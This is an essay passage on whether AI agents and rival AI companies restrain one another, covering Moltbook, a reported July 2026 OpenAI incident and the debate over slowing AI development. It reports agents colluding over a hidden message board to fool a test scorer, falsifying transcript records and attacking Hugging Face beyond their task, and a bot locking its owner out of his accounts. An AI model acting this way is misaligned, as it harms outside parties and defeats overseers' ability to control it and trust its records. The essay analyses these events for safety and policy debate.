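Mowshowitz also found the site dull. In *Welcome to Moltbook* he cited Krishnan too, adding that a third of the messages were duplicates. He thought most of the activity was real, though viral posts were the most likely to be fake, and he watched cryptocurrency promoters take over the top of the site within days. He also noticed that most of the agents, despite having thousands of different owners, were instances of one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This is a simpler explanation for the repetition than Cowen's comparison with people.

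There were some signs of agents checking each other. In a post with about 22,000 upvotes, one agent warned others that the skill files they downloaded to gain new abilities could carry an attack. But disapproval from others did not always work. One man reportedly told his bot to save the environment. It flooded the site with messages, which made it very unpopular there, and then locked him out of his own accounts. A friend stopped it by unplugging the computer it ran on. Mowshowitz guessed that the affair began as a joke and got out of hand. If the story is roughly true, the other users' disapproval had no effect on the bot.

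Moltbook also lacked the most basic safeguard in the DeepMind paper, secure identities for agents, which a reputation system needs in order to work. A security flaw exposed Moltbook's database, including the keys that would have let anyone post as any agent.

Mowshowitz was glad the Moltbook experiment had happened early, in public and mostly in English, while the damage was small. But he thought it showed that letting everything happen on its own and trusting that it will work out is "not fine". Moltbook was a weak test of collusion, however, because the agents had very little to gain by acting together against anyone.

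### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of agents did have something to gain. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability. The company intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that AI had to do much of the reading.

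Roughly 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal system, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them wanted a way to fool the program that scored the test. One agent became a leading coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little of their budget left, pressing them to run experiments that might ruin their own results but would inform the group. The agents developed conventions for vetoing or halting each other's work, but cooperation sometimes gave way to conflict. On 11 July the effort turned into a large attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

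Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in, which is the worst finding for anyone who expects agents to restrain each other. METR found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Large human conspiracies often fail because each member would rather leave the risk to somebody else, but some of these agents volunteered to take it.

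The incident is also a warning for audits of the kind Tomašev and colleagues propose, which depend on records that the agents cannot alter. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained records that agents had falsified. METR saw only small tests of this, and the stated purpose was always to trick the automated scorer, not people.

In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, a column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) wrote that the idea of using AI to counter a rogue AI had been put to a real test and "came up short". That is only half right, because although OpenAI's agents did not restrain each other, Hugging Face used another AI to defend itself, according to the newsletter post *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack*. The defending AI worked for a different owner with different interests, which is the kind of check Cowen has in mind. But it did not keep the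 attackers out, and they were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days before the company cut them off.

Mowshowitz, who wrote about the incident at length, thought things had gone wrong in a broadly predictable way and would keep doing so with worse results. He considered it lucky that the agents had attacked an outside company, because otherwise the public would not have learned about the failures inside OpenAI. He would have been more hopeful if one of the agents had told people about the message board. He suggested that some people volunteer to receive such warnings from AIs, but insisted that an AI should be very slow to report on its own user. He also said the agents were no more a hive mind than a corporation or an army is, although an army can still be dangerous to outsiders.

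No comment by Cowen on the incident is known. A defender could fairly point out that all the agents belonged to one developer. They ran on several models, but they were taking the same test and many had the same reason to cheat. Cowen's claim that collusion is unlikely was about AIs with different owners in different countries. The incident shows that agents can find each other and cooperate against their developer's wishes, but it is much weaker evidence that an American company's agents would plot with a Chinese company's.

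### How much independence is worth

The chance that many AI agents all join a plot against people depends on how separate the agents really are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten groups of AIs each have a 50 percent chance of joining. If each group decides independently, the chance that all ten join is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1 percent. If five of the groups run on one model and five on another, and copies of a model always decide alike, there are only two independent decisions, and the chance rises to 25 percent.

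A plot may not need all ten. It does if a single group that refuses can expose or block it, but otherwise fewer may be enough:

| Groups the plot needs | Ten independent groups | Two models, five groups each |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.1% | 25% |
| At least 8 | 5.5% | 25% |
| At least 6 | 38% | 25% |

If six groups are enough, the ten independent groups are the more dangerous arrangement. Cowen's checks therefore depend on both how many groups refuse and what those groups can do.

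They also depend on how trustworthy each group is, and variety helps most when the individual AIs are already fairly safe. If each group has a 90 percent chance of joining, close to the share METR found among those 533 agents, all ten join about 35 percent of the time even when they decide independently. If each has only a 1 percent chance, the two-model arrangement fails once in 10,000 cases, and the risk with ten independent groups is negligible.

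Agents in a real group would not decide independently, even if they ran on ten different models, because they could talk to each other. In July, agents that reached the message board after the attack had begun joined the attack very quickly.

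## Rival AI companies and the call to slow down, September to December 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company. In September 2026 the argument moved from agents to the companies that build them, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was the July attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

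His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Governments help them, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training new models throughout.

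Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, in a reply quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI had been asking for a slower race days before the essay appeared. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably too. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia instead advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

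There were obvious reasons to be suspicious of the call to slow down. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought the call might be sincere but would also give the leading companies time to deal with the effects of their own advances.

### Cowen's hope for a tie

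Cowen responded in a column for The Free Press, and posted part of it with further comments on 17 September. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) agreed with his co-blogger Alex Tabarrok that this was not ordinary regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to serve itself. He thought the executives meant what they said. In his view, Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, and that it would be best for the world if their own company won. Cowen wrote that they do worry about safety, but even more about somebody else winning.

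Cowen hopes that all the rival AI companies, including Meta and Google, "roughly tie for first place" in a highly competitive market. He calls the contest standard competition with much higher stakes than usual.

He did not explain how a tie would protect people, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A company whose AI was far ahead of the rest could break into its rivals' systems or help a government crush its opponents, and nobody could resist. If five companies have AI of about equal strength and one tries this, the other four can notice and fight back. The executives' low opinion of one another gives each of them a reason to watch the rest.

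The writer Ramez Naam had made a broader version of this case in July. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) compared a world run by one supposedly perfect AI with a "plural" world in which almost everybody has powerful AI. Naam argued that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who prefers the single AI.

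Naam is right about the historical record of concentrated power. His other comparisons are weaker, since printing presses and mobile phones do not act on their own, and the July attack is some evidence for the fear of runaway AI. A reader of the essay asked him to imagine "a wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Spreading a technology widely protects people only if defence keeps up with attack.

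Keeping the five companies Cowen named evenly matched would also do more to stop one company from gaining control than to stop one state. All five are American, which fits his 2024 hope that the United States would dominate AI, but the US government could give them all the same order. The best check on that government would be strong AI in other countries, which American dominance is supposed to prevent.

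### What the money shows

Cowen also proposed judging the executives' intentions by their companies' investment in computing power, which he called "the real variable to watch". Despite the talk of a pause, he wrote, companies were still racing to invest.

Spending is harder to fake than a public statement. But the test cannot distinguish an executive who doesn't want a slowdown from one who wants it only if everybody slows down, because the second will also keep buying chips until the other companies are bound to slow down. Companies also use the same chips to serve customers, build stronger models and study safety, so a company could buy more and still slow down. The share used to build stronger models would be more informative, but outsiders cannot see it unless companies let evaluators in.

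A fall in spending might not mean that AI executives have become more cautious, because companies may be building less only because investors are nervous. In November 2026 a market crash wiped out some $3 trillion. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, blamed doubts about revenue more than the prospect of regulation after the midterm elections. They cited an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

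Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI to name investments that follow from their view. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered that these people had mostly advised him to bet on AI, for example by buying Nvidia shares. They expect AI to transform the economy first, and then to carry some chance of extinction. He admitted that it was a little embarrassing for them to sound so much like the optimists. Nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, so the challenge only tests whether people believe in rapid progress, not in the danger.

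### Whether more rivals make the race riskier

Cowen's tie might prevent a takeover by one company but still make the race more dangerous for everyone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied this with a mathematical model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everybody.

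When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says competitive pressure may explain why executives ask for industry-wide rules, since common limits would relieve that pressure on all of them. It also explains why they keep buying chips in the meantime. Cowen attributes the same spending to the executives' distrust of one another, so the spending alone cannot show which explanation is right.

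In Dziuda's model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work, but above the critical number they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Two other remedies are a cautious public project and a credible promise by one firm to slow down, which in the model leads its rivals to slow down too.

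The finding that more firms mean more risk is less certain than it looks, because one of the three economists had earlier found nearly the opposite. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger comes from having two firms instead of one, and adding more makes them less reckless.

Both results are possible in a simple lottery where each company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. Suppose one company considers going 10 percent faster, which would slightly raise the risk of catastrophe.

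| Companies | Chance of winning at equal speed | Chance after going 10% faster | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to its earlier chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 21.6% | 1.6 | 7.8% |

If the company would lose only its chance at the prize in a catastrophe, the last column matters, and more rivals make speed more tempting because a company with a 20 percent chance has less to lose than one with a 50 percent chance. But if a catastrophe would mainly destroy things the company values whether or not it wins, such as its existing business or the lives of its staff, the gain in percentage points matters, and that gain is largest with two companies.

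Adding more AI companies may raise the total risk even if each one slows down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found this in the cases he calculated for one version of his model, where each company adds its own fixed source of danger.

In Gan's main example, three companies go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario as an input. The benefit of waiting also depends on his assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. If safety research taught people nothing, going slower could even raise the risk, because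 people would live longer with dangerous systems.

Gan's most interesting result for Cowen is that if every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A tie therefore makes the race safer if no one can break it, but it is much less reassuring if each company thinks one more push would put it in front, which is how Cowen describes the executives. In practice, companies also publish late and incompletely, and what they publish helps foreign rivals.

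Two other papers suggest that being level with competitors is at least safer than being behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed their opponents were more likely to choose the unsafe option. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), tied firms can both pause as long as their AI is not too far beyond what safety methods can handle, but a firm that is behind always races. In a market with five or more companies, though, at least one is usually behind.

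All this research addresses only one part of the claim about companies, which is whether they would hurry too much. It does not address the claim about agents. The Chicago model weighs speed against safety, so it cannot show whether having fewer companies is worth the risk that one of them abuses its power.

### How close the companies are

The leading companies may already be nearly tied, as Cowen wants. In spring 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #162* that the lasting parity between their models needed an explanation. In September, Karpf described Anthropic as ahead, but much of his evidence was commercial, such as two profitable quarters in a row. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.

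Outsiders can compare only the models that companies have released. The leading companies have stronger ones in-house, so one company could be further ahead than outsiders can tell.

It is also unclear how much this competition rewards safety. In *Pick Your Poison*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded in August 2026, Mowshowitz gave two examples of customers tolerating badly aligned models. GPT-4o flattered its users absurdly, and some of them still want it back. Another OpenAI model, o3, often lied, but people used it because it was the best at reasoning. He granted that customers want reliability and that this has helped Anthropic, but said they want capability more.

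Amodei gave some contrary evidence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that when new employees turned down other companies and told them they had chosen Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. Competition for employees does put pressure on companies, but only over practices that job candidates can see and care about.

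### Mowshowitz's case for coordination

Mowshowitz does not trust companies to fix this problem individually. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which it sets an example that others must match. To stay influential, Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too. Since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second or joint first place, Mowshowitz saw little reason for Anthropic to insist on leading, a narrow point on which he and Cowen are close.

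On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan argues that it therefore will not slow the race.

Mowshowitz supports legislation. Amodei's second essay proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and broader pacing. Mowshowitz strongly agreed that states should be free to go further and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. He thought liability was vital but not enough, because a company cannot pay damages after a catastrophe that destroys it along with everybody else, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent one.

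In the August interview he had said that the limits should apply to training runs and to the computing power that companies can use on unreleased models. He thought delaying public releases would be the wrong approach, because companies could still use stronger models in private to build the next ones. As an easy first step, he suggested an antitrust exemption that would let companies test each other's models and make safety agreements.

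He also argued that people would lose little by waiting. If people in 2020 had been offered much safer AI in exchange for always being three months behind, he thought they would have accepted at once, since they would get the same future three months later. The example works for a short delay that applies to everyone, but less well for a delay that China ignores or one that lasts several years, during which people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. In December he agreed with Amodei that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to slow China down.

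The most serious objection to limits like these is that somebody has to enforce them. An agency that can inspect and stop every large training run has great power, and rules written with the help of today's leading companies may keep new ones out. Mowshowitz does not deny this. He told the podcast that if one group controls AI, many problems become easier, because it need not fear a more ruthless competitor and can reserve some decisions for people, but that group then makes those decisions for everyone. If nobody has that control, competition pushes people to hand more and more of civilisation to AI, as he had argued since 2023. "None of these decisions are good," he said. "All of them sound terrifying." He thought many people who fear concentrated power choose uncontrolled competition without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to its dangers.

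He concluded that people should slow down while they look for something better. This is more modest than asking for a hegemon, because five companies can all obey a speed limit and stay in business.

A speed limit might even help preserve Cowen's tie. Mowshowitz worries that the time an AI needs to build its successor could shrink from a month to a week. A company one month ahead would then be four generations ahead instead of one, and its rivals might never catch up. If he is right, an unrestricted race could produce the single dominant company that Cowen hopes competition will prevent. But Mowshowitz's answer is less convincing on government power. Outside evaluators and stricter state laws would spread out some of the authority, but the federal government could still decide who may build the most powerful AI.
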